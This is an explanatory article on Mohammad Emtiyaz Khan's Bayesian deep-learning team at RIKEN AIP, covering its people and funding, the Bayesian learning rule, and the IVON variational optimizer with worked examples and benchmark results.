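# RIKEN AIP's Approximate Bayesian Inference Team under Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan

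## The team and the Bayesian ideas it starts from

The Adaptive Bayesian Intelligence Team is a machine-learning research group at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP), a Tokyo institute within RIKEN, Japan's national research organisation. Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, who received his PhD in machine learning from the University of British Columbia in 2012, has led the group from the start. The group works on Bayesian deep learning, which trains neural networks while tracking how uncertain each of their parameters is. Khan argues that networks trained this way can give more reliable confidence levels for their answers and learn new information without full retraining.

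### People, money and a second home in Germany

The centre opened in April 2016, and Khan became a team leader there that October, according to his *News* page. The group was then called the Approximate Bayesian Inference Team. A March 2025 poster, Khan's *Approximate Bayesian Inference Team* (2025), still used that name, but the centre's July 2025 brochure (RIKEN AIP, 2025) used the current name, which has the same abbreviation, ABI.

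The team is small. In late November 2026 RIKEN AIP listed thirteen people: Khan, one research scientist (Christopher Anders), one postdoctoral researcher (Keigo Nishida), five visiting scientists, three student trainees and two part-time workers. Temporary members have done much of the work over the years, and RIKEN AIP's *Team ABI* page lists more than sixty past members and collaborators, many of them interns. In July 2026 RIKEN's *Adaptive Bayesian Intelligence Team* page had sixteen names, including Thomas Möllenhoff as deputy director, but he is not on the November list. Möllenhoff, a tenured senior research scientist, joined as a postdoc in 2020 and co-wrote many of the team's main papers. It is unclear whether he has left.

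Khan now has a second post, as a full professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt. He started on 1 June 2026, according to TU Darmstadt's *New to the department* (2026). The university described his RIKEN job as a previous one, but that looks premature. RIKEN AIP still listed him as team director in November, and its *Seeking a research scientist or a postdoctoral researcher* offered a place on the team from April 2027. He also advertised for staff in Germany, in *4 PhD and 2 post-doc positions at TU Darmstadt on Continual Adaptation* (2026), for a new group of the same name from September 2026. He appears to run two groups at once, and it is unclear how long he will continue to lead the one in Tokyo. The Tokyo team remained open after the centre's reorganisation in the spring, when eight other teams closed, according to RIKEN AIP's *Organization* page.

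The Bayes-Duality project is by far the largest grant on Khan's own list. Japan's CREST programme and the French research agency ANR fund it jointly from 2021 to 2026. Khan lists it at roughly USD 2.23 million. He gave $2.76 million at the launch, and the yen's fall in between probably explains most of the difference. His partners are Rio Yokota at the Institute of Science Tokyo, Kenichi Bannai at Keio University and Julyan Arbel at the French institute INRIA, according to the project's *The 4th Bayes-Duality Workshop 2026* (2026).

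In optimization, duality means that some problems about one set of unknowns can be restated as problems about another. For example, one can ask how much each training example should count instead of what value each weight of a model should take. The theory is straightforward for convex problems, whose loss has a single valley, but the loss of a neural network has many. The Bayes-Duality Project proposes that something like duality returns when one works with probability distributions over the weights. A measure of how much each example matters could then help a system decide which ones to keep in memory.

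The team currently aims to develop "sustainable and transparent" AI systems, according to RIKEN AIP (2026). Sustainable means less dependent on extremely large data sets, computation and energy, and transparent means that people can understand how the system works. The team intends to achieve both through "quick and continual adaptation, similarly to humans and animals".

### One setting of the weights, or a distribution over them

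A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written collectively as θ. Ordinary training looks for the single θ with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs match the training data. The trained network contains only that θ, with no record of whether a very different θ would have fitted the data almost as well.

Bayesian learning keeps a probability distribution over θ instead. It begins with a prior, p(θ), which says how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. It then weighs each setting by the likelihood, p(D | θ), the probability of the data D if θ were correct. Bayes' rule combines them:

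p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameter values given the data. The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over all parameter values the prior allows, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one.

A simple example shows the benefit. A model has one parameter, θ, its estimate of a fixed quantity, and measurements of that quantity scatter around the true value with variance 1. The prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If four measurements average 2.5, ordinary least-squares training returns only θ = 2.5, while Bayes' rule returns a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/5. The calculation is easiest with precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior and the four measurements each contribute a precision of 1, for a total of 5, and the posterior mean is the precision-weighted average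 (1 × 0 + 4 × 2.5) / 5 = 2.

The variance of 1/5 measures uncertainty about the parameter, which textbooks call epistemic uncertainty. It shrinks with more data and would be 1/100 after 99 measurements. The scatter of the measurements themselves, called aleatoric uncertainty, keeps a variance of 1 regardless of how much data there is. A forecast of the next measurement has to include both, so its variance is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2.

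An ordinary image classifier outputs probabilities, so this distinction is easy to miss. Those probabilities can express noise in the data, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, which no amount of extra training data will settle. But the network computes them as though its θ were certainly right. In a Bayesian model, plausible settings of θ can give different predictions for a kind of image absent from the training set, which is a sign that more data would help.

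### Calibration

One can measure whether a model's confidence deserves trust by comparing it with how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if the two agree. For example, a classifier that makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence matches perfectly if 90 of them are right. If only 75 are right, the model is overconfident, with a gap of 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. One sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each difference by the group's share of all predictions:

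ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, n is the total, and a lower ECE means better calibration. If the same classifier also made 300 predictions at 60% confidence and got 180 right, that group's gap would be zero, and the ECE over all 400 would be (100/400) × 0.15 = 0.0375.

A low ECE alone doesn't show that predictions are useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped, and overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same group can cancel out. ECE should therefore be reported with accuracy, and comparisons between methods are fair only when they use the same grouping. Calibration also doesn't separate the two sources of uncertainty, since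 one confidence figure can mix doubt about θ with noise in the data.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. The Bayes-Duality Project presents it as the central defect of deep learning, because it means that adding knowledge requires retraining from scratch on old and new data together. In practice, engineers routinely fine-tune large models on new material without starting over, and they limit forgetting by keeping the changes small or mixing in old examples. Forgetting is still a real problem, and these precautions cost money or require keeping the old data.

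If a second batch of five measurements, averaging 4, arrives in the toy model, training on that batch alone moves θ to 4 and erases the first batch's influence. The Bayesian procedure instead uses the old posterior, with mean 2 and precision 5, as the new prior. The new batch adds another 5 to the precision, and the mean becomes (5 × 2 + 5 × 4) / 10 = 3. Applying Bayes' rule to all nine measurements at once gives exactly the same distribution. The first four measurements can therefore be discarded, because the old posterior's mean and precision contain all the information from them that the update needs.

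This holds for any model, as long as the posterior is exact and the two batches are independent given θ. In symbols:

p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) p(θ | D₁)

For a real network the posterior is never exact, so each update starts from a slightly wrong summary of the past, and the errors can build up.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

p(D) is hard to compute because it requires an average over every possible θ. The one-parameter Gaussian model has a formula for this average, but a neural network does not. Brute force is infeasible because trying ten values for each of a million weights means 10^1,000,000 combinations. The posterior would also be hard to store. A Gaussian over a million weights that records how each pair varies together needs about half a trillion numbers, or two terabytes at four bytes each, and a million weights is tiny by current standards. Researchers therefore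 approximate the posterior, and the main approaches differ in what they give up.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinarily trained network and measures how sharply the loss curves around the solution, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If a small change to a weight raises the loss sharply, the data determine that weight closely and its precision is high. If the loss barely changes, many other values would fit almost as well, and the precision is low. Laplace's method fits a Gaussian with the trained θ as its mean and the Hessian as its precision matrix. In the toy model, with the prior counted as part of the loss, the second derivative is 5, which is the exact posterior precision. Khan's 2022 poster, *Approximate Bayesian Inference Team*, describes how the team uses a Laplace approximation, with an estimate of the Hessian that takes little compute,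 to choose a network's architecture from training data alone. The method can mislead because it measures curvature at a single point, and the loss may curve differently a short distance away.

Dropout sampling takes even less computation. Dropout switches off random units of the network at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but if they leave it on and run the same input many times, the answers vary, and the spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. That spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which people usually choose by hand.

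A deep ensemble is a handful of networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting points. Averaging their predictions tends to work well and is a hard baseline to beat. But training compute grows in proportion to the number of networks, which is a serious drawback for a large language model. An ensemble also doesn't provide a precision for each weight, which the toy model needed to retain what it had learned from past data.

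### The variational objective

Variational learning, the approach at the centre of the team's work, turns the search for a posterior into an optimization problem. One picks a manageable family of distributions and looks for the member q that minimises

E_q[ Σ_i ℓ_i(θ) ] + KL( q(θ) ‖ p(θ) )

In the expected loss term, ℓ_i(θ) is the loss on training example i, and E_q is the average over settings of θ drawn from q. Typical draws from a good q must therefore all fit the data, which is a stricter requirement than having one good setting in the middle. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another: KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ) ]. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value.

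If the expected loss were the whole objective, q would shrink to a spike at the best-fitting θ, which is ordinary training again. The KL term prevents this. For a single weight with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and a Gaussian q with mean m and precision s, it works out as

KL = ½ ( m² + 1/s − 1 + log s )

The log s part grows without limit as q narrows, which penalises false certainty. The m² part penalises large weights and is known in ordinary deep learning as weight decay. For the toy model's four measurements, minimising the objective over m and s gives m = 2 and s = 5, the exact posterior.

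When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the objective equals KL( q ‖ posterior ) minus log p(D). Since p(D) does not depend on q, minimising the objective finds the member of the family closest to the true posterior without computing the intractable average that defines p(D).

The closest approximation depends, however, on the family of distributions q is chosen from. The usual choice for large networks is a Gaussian with one mean and one precision per weight, which only doubles how many numbers must be stored. IVON, the team's optimizer for large networks, uses this form. This Gaussian treats the weights as independent, so it comes out too narrow when the true posterior correlates them, for example when one weight can rise only if another falls. A single Gaussian also typically settles around one valley of the loss and misses others that fit the data as well. An ensemble has a better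 chance of covering them.

At the minimum of the variational objective, the precision of a Gaussian q equals the Hessian averaged over draws from q, again with the prior counted as part of the loss. If q has one precision per weight, the same holds for the Hessian's diagonal entries. Laplace's method uses the curvature at a single point, so a narrow dip in the loss affects it more than it affects variational learning, which averages curvature over the region q covers. Since q and this average depend on each other, an algorithm has to find them together, one step at a time. Khan's Bayesian learning rule is a general recipe for taking those steps.

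## The Bayesian learning rule

The Bayesian learning rule (BLR) is an update that moves q a little closer to the optimum at each step. Khan developed its general form with Håvard Rue of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Khan and Rue (2021) claimed in *The Bayesian Learning Rule* that many well-known learning algorithms, including Newton's method, the Kalman filter, Adam and dropout, are this one algorithm with different choices of distribution and approximation. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2023.

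### The update

It helps to rearrange the variational objective slightly. Let L(θ) = Σ_i ℓ_i(θ) − log p(θ), so that the prior counts as part of the loss. The objective is then

E_q[ L(θ) ] − H(q)

where H(q) = −E_q[ log q(θ) ] is the entropy of q, which grows as q spreads out.

The rule looks for q within an exponential family, a type of family that covers Gaussians, coin-flip (Bernoulli) distributions and many other standard cases. Its members have the form

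q(θ) = h(θ) exp( ⟨λ, T(θ)⟩ − A(λ) )

Here T(θ) is a fixed list of functions of θ, which for a Gaussian are θ and θ². The natural parameters λ are the weights on those functions, A(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one, and h(θ) is a fixed factor, often constant. One can also identify q by its expectation parameters, μ = E_q[ T(θ) ], which are the averages of the same functions. For a single weight and a Gaussian with mean m and precision S,

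λ = ( S m, −S/2 ) and μ = ( m, m² + 1/S )

The Bayesian learning rule is

λ ← λ − ρ ∇̃_λ ( E_q[ L(θ) ] − H(q) )

where ρ is the step size and ∇̃ stands for the natural gradient.

In ordinary gradient descent, the length of a step is the distance the parameters move, which is a poor guide to how much a distribution changes. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian by 1 hardly matters if its standard deviation is 10, and the KL divergence between old and new is 0.005. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same shift leaves almost no overlap and the divergence is 50. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F(λ), where F(λ) measures how quickly q changes with λ.

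Inverting F would be hopeless for a large network, but exponential families offer a way around it. In such a family μ is the first derivative of A(λ) and F is the second, so F is also the rate at which μ changes with λ. By the chain rule,

∇_λ = F(λ) ∇_μ, and therefore F(λ)⁻¹ ∇_λ = ∇_μ

The natural gradient in λ is just the plain gradient in μ. When h is constant, the gradient of the entropy in μ is −λ, and the rule becomes

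λ ← (1 − ρ) λ − ρ ∇_μ E_q[ L(θ) ]

### Gradient descent and Newton's method

Suppose first that q is a Gaussian whose variance stays at 1, so that only its mean is left to learn. Its entropy never changes and drops out of the problem. Both λ and μ equal m, and the rule is

m ← m − ρ ∇_m E_q[ L(θ) ]

This is gradient descent on the loss averaged over q. To recover ordinary gradient descent, Khan and Rue use the delta method, which replaces a function's average over a distribution with its value at the mean. The averaged gradient becomes L′(m), and the update becomes m ← m − ρ L′(m).

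If the rule also has to learn the precision S, it needs the gradients in both expectation parameters. For a Gaussian, the derivative of E_q[L] with respect to the mean is E_q[L′], and with respect to the variance it is ½ E_q[L″]. Rewriting these in terms of μ gives

∇_μ₁ E_q[L] = E_q[L′] − m E_q[L″] and ∇_μ₂ E_q[L] = ½ E_q[L″]

Putting the μ₂ gradient into the update for −S/2 and multiplying by −2 gives

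S_new = (1 − ρ) S + ρ E_q[L″]

The update for S m is S_new m_new = (1 − ρ) S m − ρ E_q[L′] + ρ m E_q[L″]. The terms containing m add up to S_new m, so

m_new = m − ρ E_q[L′] / S_new

The precision is a running average of the curvature, so the mean moves in shorter steps where the loss curves more sharply. With the delta method and ρ = 1, the update is Newton's method.

Take the loss L(θ) = ½ · 4(θ − 3)², which has slope 4(θ − 3) and curvature 4, and start from m = 0 and S = 1 with ρ = 0.5. The new precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. The slope at the mean is −12, so the new mean is 0.5 × 12 / 2.5 = 2.4. Further steps give:

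| Step | S | m | S m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 2.77 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.625 | 2.90 | 10.5 |
| Limit | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Each step halves the remaining distance in the natural parameters, as the columns for S and S m show. Gradient descent with the same start and step size would alternate between 0 and 6 forever, because it has no estimate of the curvature to shorten its steps.

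With ρ = 1, the rule reaches S = 4 and m = 3 in one step. It also needs only one step to reach the exact posterior in the earlier model with four measurements. One step with ρ = 1 reproduces Bayes' rule in any conjugate model, where the likelihood, as a function of θ, has the same exponential form as the prior. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, is an example.

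The delta method is exact in this example because the slope is linear and the curvature is constant. For other losses, its error can be large. If L(θ) = θ⁴, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the delta method gives a precision of zero and an infinitely wide q. Averaging the curvature over q instead gives S = 12/S, so the precision has a sensible value of S ≈ 3.5.

Khan and Rue use the delta method to interpret ordinary training as a crude approximation to Bayesian learning. They reject the more familiar argument that a trained network is a posterior concentrated at a single point, because the entropy of such a posterior is minus infinity, which makes the objective meaningless.

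### What the other algorithms require

Some algorithms on the list follow almost directly, while others need several further steps. Khan and Rue set out the requirements in a table, from which these rows come:

| Algorithm | Distribution q | Approximations |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate Bayes | Exponential family | None; ρ = 1 |
| Gradient descent | Gaussian, fixed covariance | Delta method |
| Newton's method | Gaussian | Delta method |
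| Laplace's method | Gaussian | Delta method |
| Dropout | Mixture of Gaussians | Delta method, minibatches, simplified mixture |
| Straight-through estimator | Bernoulli | Delta method, minibatches |
| RMSprop and Adam | Gaussian, one precision per weight | Delta method, minibatches, substitute for the Hessian, square root, slowly changing scales |

Laplace's method is the easiest deep-learning case because the delta method simply replaces the average curvature at the optimum with the curvature at the trained weights.

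For dropout, q is a mixture of two Gaussians for the weights leaving each unit of the network. The first is centered on the learned values, and the second is a narrow spike at zero, representing a unit that is switched off. The derivation ignores the spread of the first Gaussian and assumes that the two barely overlap. The result is a Newton-like method that computes its gradients with some units switched off, and fixing the precision reduces it to the usual gradient descent with dropout.

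Adam is the hardest algorithm to derive from the rule. Besides the delta method, the derivation uses gradients estimated from minibatches, which are small random samples of the data. It replaces the Hessian with squared gradients and then divides by the square root of their running average. Because Adam also has momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, Khan and Rue add a momentum term to the rule. They assume that the scale for each weight changes slowly, which simplifies the extra terms.

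### What the unification explains

The derivation does not explain why Adam works. Two of its five approximations change how the algorithm behaves, so a good argument for dividing by curvature does not necessarily support Adam. In the worked example, the curvature is 4 everywhere, but the squared gradient is 144 at θ = 0 and zero at the minimum. Adam's first step would be about as long as its learning rate, whatever the slope or curvature, whereas the rule's first step covers 80% of the distance to the minimum.

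Khan and Rue expressly decline to claim that these algorithms succeed because they follow from the rule, and say they use it only to bring out the algorithms' "inherent Bayesian nature". But in their closing discussion they suggest that methods which have stood the test of time may all be approximations to a single optimal learning algorithm. This is speculation, and the derivations can't test it, because they start from algorithms already known to work. With so much freedom to choose approximations, one could presumably derive plenty of bad algorithms too. As Khan and Rue note, Laurence Aitchison obtained similar optimizers by a different route in 2020, treating training as a Bayesian filtering problem, and also proposed a justification for the square root.

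Adam's designers chose to keep a running average of squared gradients. The Bayesian learning rule explains this average as a consequence of the entropy term, which supplies the factor 1 − ρ.

The straight-through estimator is a better example. Engineers use it to train networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so the loss has no ordinary gradient. They keep a hidden real number for each weight, round it to its sign to run the network, and then apply the resulting gradient to the hidden number as if no rounding had happened. It was unclear why this should work. If q gives each weight a probability p of being +1, the average loss varies smoothly with p, so it has a gradient. The hidden number then corresponds to the natural parameter, ½ log( p / (1 − p) ), and removing the randomness from the rule gives the estimator's gradient. The match isn't exact because the estimator lacks the 1 − ρ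 factor, but the rule supplies a well-defined objective, which the original method didn't have.

Undoing some of Adam's approximations to see whether this gives a better optimizer is a fairer test of the rule, and the team arrived at VOGN and IVON this way.

### What was new

Much of the mathematics is older than the rule. The Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari developed natural gradients for machine learning in the 1990s. He also proposed a duality between likelihoods and posteriors, which Khan and Möllenhoff (2026) extended in *A Generalization of Amari's Bayesian Duality*. Masa-aki Sato applied natural gradients to variational Bayes around 2000, and Antti Honkela and Matthew Hoffman, each working with colleagues, later popularised this use. In 2013, Tim Salimans and David Knowles derived the condition that an optimal q must satisfy. Yann Ollivier's information-geometric optimization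 is similar, but it optimizes black-box functions and has no entropy term.

The update extends methods for variational inference that Khan published with Wu Lin in 2017 and with Didrik Nielsen in 2018. Khan and Rue mainly broadened their scope, turning a technique for approximating posteriors into a general way to derive learning algorithms, including ones that nobody had thought of as Bayesian.

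They also complained that textbooks and reviews had "entirely missed" the importance of natural gradients for Bayesian inference. In *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, Khan (2025) was more generous to his predecessors, saying that neither the connection nor its consequences were new. He argues that λ must equal the natural gradient of the expected negative loss at the optimum, so every variational method has to deal with natural gradients, directly or indirectly. This doesn't mean every method must compute them, since plain gradient descent can reach the same optimum without forming a Fisher matrix. Khan compares this to linear regression, where gradient descent and Newton's method solve the same equations at different speeds. The practical advantage of natural gradients is that they usually reach the optimum faster.

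### Convergence and later extensions

Proving that they converge has been surprisingly hard, even when the loss is convex, because averaging the loss over q can produce a function that is not convex in q's parameters. For example, |θ| is convex, but its average under a Gaussian with mean 0 is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. This average is linear in the standard deviation but concave in the variance, so the usual tools of convex optimization fail if one describes q by its variance. They also fail for the natural and expectation parameters.

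Navish Kumar and Aurelien Lucchi of the University of Basel, with Möllenhoff and Khan, avoided the problem in *Optimization Guarantees for Square-Root Natural-Gradient Variational Inference* (2025) by updating a square root of the covariance matrix. They proved that the gap to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step if the step size is small enough, the curvature of the loss lies between two positive bounds and the covariance stays bounded.

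The guarantee covers the square-root variant, not the Newton-like update derived above. The variant no longer reaches the exact solution in one step on a quadratic loss. In the worked example, its first step at ρ = 0.5 would overshoot to m = 6 because it divides by the old precision. In tests on logistic regression, Kumar and colleagues found that the original update usually did slightly better than the variant. The proof also assumes exact averages over the data, so it has little bearing on deep learning, where the loss is not convex and the gradients are noisy.

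A non-convex loss causes a more basic problem. If S = 1 and the average curvature is −3, a step with ρ = 0.5 gives a precision of −1, which no Gaussian can have. Khan and Rue assume that this doesn't happen and note that users may need to shorten or correct a step to prevent it. *Variational Learning with Lie Group Exponential Families*, by Kıral, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), builds the constraint into the update. A Lie group is, roughly, a smooth space with an operation whose results stay in that space. Positive numbers under multiplication are one example, and an algorithm that only multiplies a variance by positive factors keeps it positive. Kıral and most of his co-authors, including Khan, have RIKEN affiliations. They proved that a linear approximation to their update recovers the Bayesian learning rule whenever the exponential family has this group structure.

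*Log-Normal Multiplicative Dynamics for Stable Low-Precision Training of Large Networks* (2025), another RIKEN paper, by Nishida, Kıral and colleagues, also builds on multiplication. Neuroscientists have found that the strengths of biological synapses follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a Gaussian. The paper uses log-normal distributions for q and derives an algorithm that applies both its noise and its regularization by multiplication. The algorithm trained a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, and the language model GPT-2 from scratch. Training stayed stable and accurate even with low-precision numbers in the forward calculations, and using such numbers could save energy on suitable hardware.

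Researchers in Lisbon led the most radical extension of the rule, with Möllenhoff and Khan among the co-authors. The original rule depends on the KL divergence, which is infinite if q gives any probability to values that the prior rules out, so the rule is unsuitable for distributions whose range changes during training. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entropy and the divergence with more general versions that keep the simple additive update. This allows a q that is zero beyond a certain distance from the mean, or one with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

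These variants require changing only a few lines of IVON's code. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the heavy-tailed version had the highest accuracy and the bounded version had the best calibration. On the harder CIFAR image sets, a variant that treats each weight separately was competitive with a highly tuned IVON without extra tuning. Sklaviadis and colleagues left language models to future work.

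## Training large networks that know their own uncertainty

When the team developed VOGN and IVON, its optimizers based on the Bayesian learning rule, it was commonly believed that variational learning could not give a large network both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. Early methods, from 2011 onwards, treated the mean and spread of each weight as ordinary parameters and ran gradient descent on both. They showed promise on small problems but did not scale to larger networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) list researchers' explanations for this, including noisy gradients and poor priors. Researchers also questioned, in several theoretical papers, whether the approach could ever work.

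### From VOGN to IVON

Adam uses the squared minibatch gradient in place of curvature, but this value can be zero even when each training example strongly constrains a weight. For example, if two examples give gradients of +3 and −3, their average is 0 and so is its square. VOGN (Variational Online Gauss–Newton), which Kazuki Osawa, Khan and colleagues published in 2019, squares each example's gradient before averaging and gets 9.

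VOGN gave promising results on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. But deep-learning software normally computes only the average gradient of a minibatch, and extracting the gradient for each example roughly doubled the computation. VOGN also needed a damping constant that is not part of the Bayesian framework.

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) avoids both problems. It adapts an update that Wu Lin, Mark Schmidt and Khan published in 2020, and an early version won both tracks of a NeurIPS 2021 competition on approximate Bayesian inference. The organisers computed a reference posterior on hundreds of specialised chips using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow simulation method, and scored entries by how closely their predictions matched the reference. The winning entry averaged several separately trained IVON networks. It agreed with the reference on 78.7% of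 CIFAR-10 images, against 77.8% for the runner-up, though the runner-up was slightly ahead on medical images. The competition measured fidelity to the exact posterior, which isn't quite the same as usefulness, since a bad prior leads to a bad posterior even if the computation is accurate.

### One step of IVON

For each weight, IVON stores a mean m, a running average of the gradient g and a running average of the curvature h. Adam also stores three numbers per weight, so the variance needs no extra storage. Leaving out a start-up correction to g, one step goes as follows:

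1. Draw a weight θ = m + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian.
2. Compute the minibatch gradient ĝ at θ.
3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ (θ − m) / σ².
4. Move g a little towards ĝ and h a little towards ĥ.
5. Update the mean: m ← m − α (g + δm) / (h + δ).
6. Set the new spread: σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ)).

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior, and λ is usually the number of training examples.

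The third step estimates the second derivative from a single gradient, which works on average. An example is the earlier loss ½ · 4(θ − 3)², which has curvature 4, with m = 0 and σ = 0.5. If the draw is θ = 0.5, the gradient is −10 and the estimate is −10 × 0.5 / 0.25 = −20. If the draw is θ = −0.5, the gradient is −14 and the estimate is +28. The two estimates average to 4, the true curvature, although each is far off.

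With estimates this noisy, h has to change very slowly. In many of the experiments each new estimate gets a weight of only one in 100,000. A negative estimate could also push the precision below zero, the problem that Khan and Rue left to the user. Lin, Schmidt and Khan added a small correction to the update of h:

½ (1 − β₂)² (h − ĥ)² / (h + δ)

where 1 − β₂ is the weight of the new estimate. In the earlier example, where a precision of 1 fell to −1, the correction adds 2 and brings it back to 1. In general h + δ can't lose more than half its value in one step.

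The last step calculates each weight's uncertainty from its curvature. With λ = 1.2 million, σ is about 0.009 for a weight with h + δ = 0.01, and about 0.0009 for a weight with h + δ = 1, which the data determine more closely.

Shen and colleagues also tested how much the curvature estimate matters by training a small network on CIFAR-10 with three versions of it. Squared minibatch gradients, as in Adam, gave 88.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.070. VOGN's version gave 92.4% and 0.008, and IVON's gave 92.6% and 0.009 with little more than half of VOGN's memory. So Adam's shortcut is a drawback when one wants a posterior, and replacing it here improved both accuracy and calibration.

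### The 2024 results

The language-model experiment used the GPT-2 architecture, which was small and old by 2024. Shen and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on about 49 billion tokens of web text, and compared IVON with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam for language models. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that the model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing between. With 773 million parameters, perplexity was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. IVON also lowered perplexity for the two smaller models, by 0.2 and 0.4 relative to AdamW.

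These gains are modest (0.4 at the largest size is about 1% of the loss), and the comparison slightly favours IVON because the researchers chose its settings by a grid search on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work. IVON also took 19% to 23% longer on the two smaller models, which they attribute to sampling and unoptimized code. Still, nobody had trained language models of this size with a variational method before, and the result shows that it is possible.

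For images, they added stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as a baseline. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | 64.1% | 0.278 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | 74.5% | 0.113 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 | 74.5% | 0.152 |
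| IVON, average of 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.021 |

SGD is the fairer comparison, because AdamW overfitted badly on the smaller data set. Most of IVON's improvement in calibration over SGD comes from averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from the posterior. With the mean weights alone, IVON's calibration was barely better than SGD's on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-100. In some cases SGD did better even than the averaged predictions. With a small ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, for example, it had slightly higher accuracy and a third of the ECE.

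A deep ensemble of five SGD networks reached 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.7% for a single IVON model, and assigned higher likelihood to the right answers. IVON had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.008 against 0.014. An ensemble of five IVON networks beat both on accuracy (94.4%) and likelihood, but its ECE rose to 0.029. On artificially corrupted images, IVON did best when the damage was mild. When it was severe, SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights SGD visits late in training, did clearly better than IVON.

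The variances can also show which training examples matter. A model is sensitive to an example if its prediction for it is both wrong and uncertain. For the "great white shark" class in ImageNet, the most sensitive examples included a picture dominated by a woman's face. Adding up these sensitivities gives an estimate of how well the model would do on unseen data, without a test set. IVON's estimate followed the true test loss closely, whereas AdamW's fell towards zero. But the researchers chose the starting value of h partly because it made this estimate accurate, so a user without test data might get a less accurate one.

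The starting value of h can strongly affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.7% with a starting value of 0.5, 86.7% with 0.01 and 9.9% with 0.001, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. But the GPT-2 runs used 0.001 successfully, so there's no universally safe choice.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. IVON works poorly with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from each minibatch, and their ImageNet network used a different kind of normalization. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since 64 draws need 64 passes through the network for every prediction. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026), by Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues including Möllenhoff, reduces this to one pass that takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary one.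 The method carries a mean and a variance through each layer and uses held-out data to correct the accumulated errors.

### Why the solutions may generalize better

Better uncertainty doesn't explain why IVON's mean weights are often more accurate than SGD's. Shen and colleagues suggest that variational learning looks for flat regions of the loss. If q is a narrow Gaussian around m, the average loss for one weight is approximately

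L(m) + ½ σ² L″(m)

so sharp curvature counts as a cost. With σ = 0.1, a valley with loss 0.10 and curvature 100 has an average loss of 0.60. A shallower valley with loss 0.20 and curvature 4 has an average of only 0.22, and variational learning prefers it. A flat solution should suffer less when new data shift the loss slightly. Möllenhoff and Khan had shown in 2023 that sharpness-aware minimization, a popular method for finding flat solutions, optimizes a relaxed version of the same average.

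At NeurIPS 2025, Avrajit Ghosh and colleagues, including Khan and Möllenhoff, argued that noise in the weights forces training out of some valleys where gradient descent could have stayed. Gradient descent with step size ρ can't settle in a valley whose curvature exceeds 2/ρ, because each step overshoots by more than the last. Noise lowers this threshold by an amount that depends on the shape of q and the number of draws per step.

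This explains why the solutions are flatter, but only partly explains why they should be better. In a network that multiplies two weights, doubling the first and halving the second changes the curvature but leaves every prediction the same. Flatness therefore can't fully explain why a network generalizes, unless one also specifies how to measure it.

### Language models with billions of weights

Later work moved to larger models by training only a small part of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and learns a correction to each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 48,000 numbers instead of 9 million. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), Cong, Daheim and colleagues, including Khan and Möllenhoff, trained these numbers with IVON and then set the most uncertain 10% to zero.

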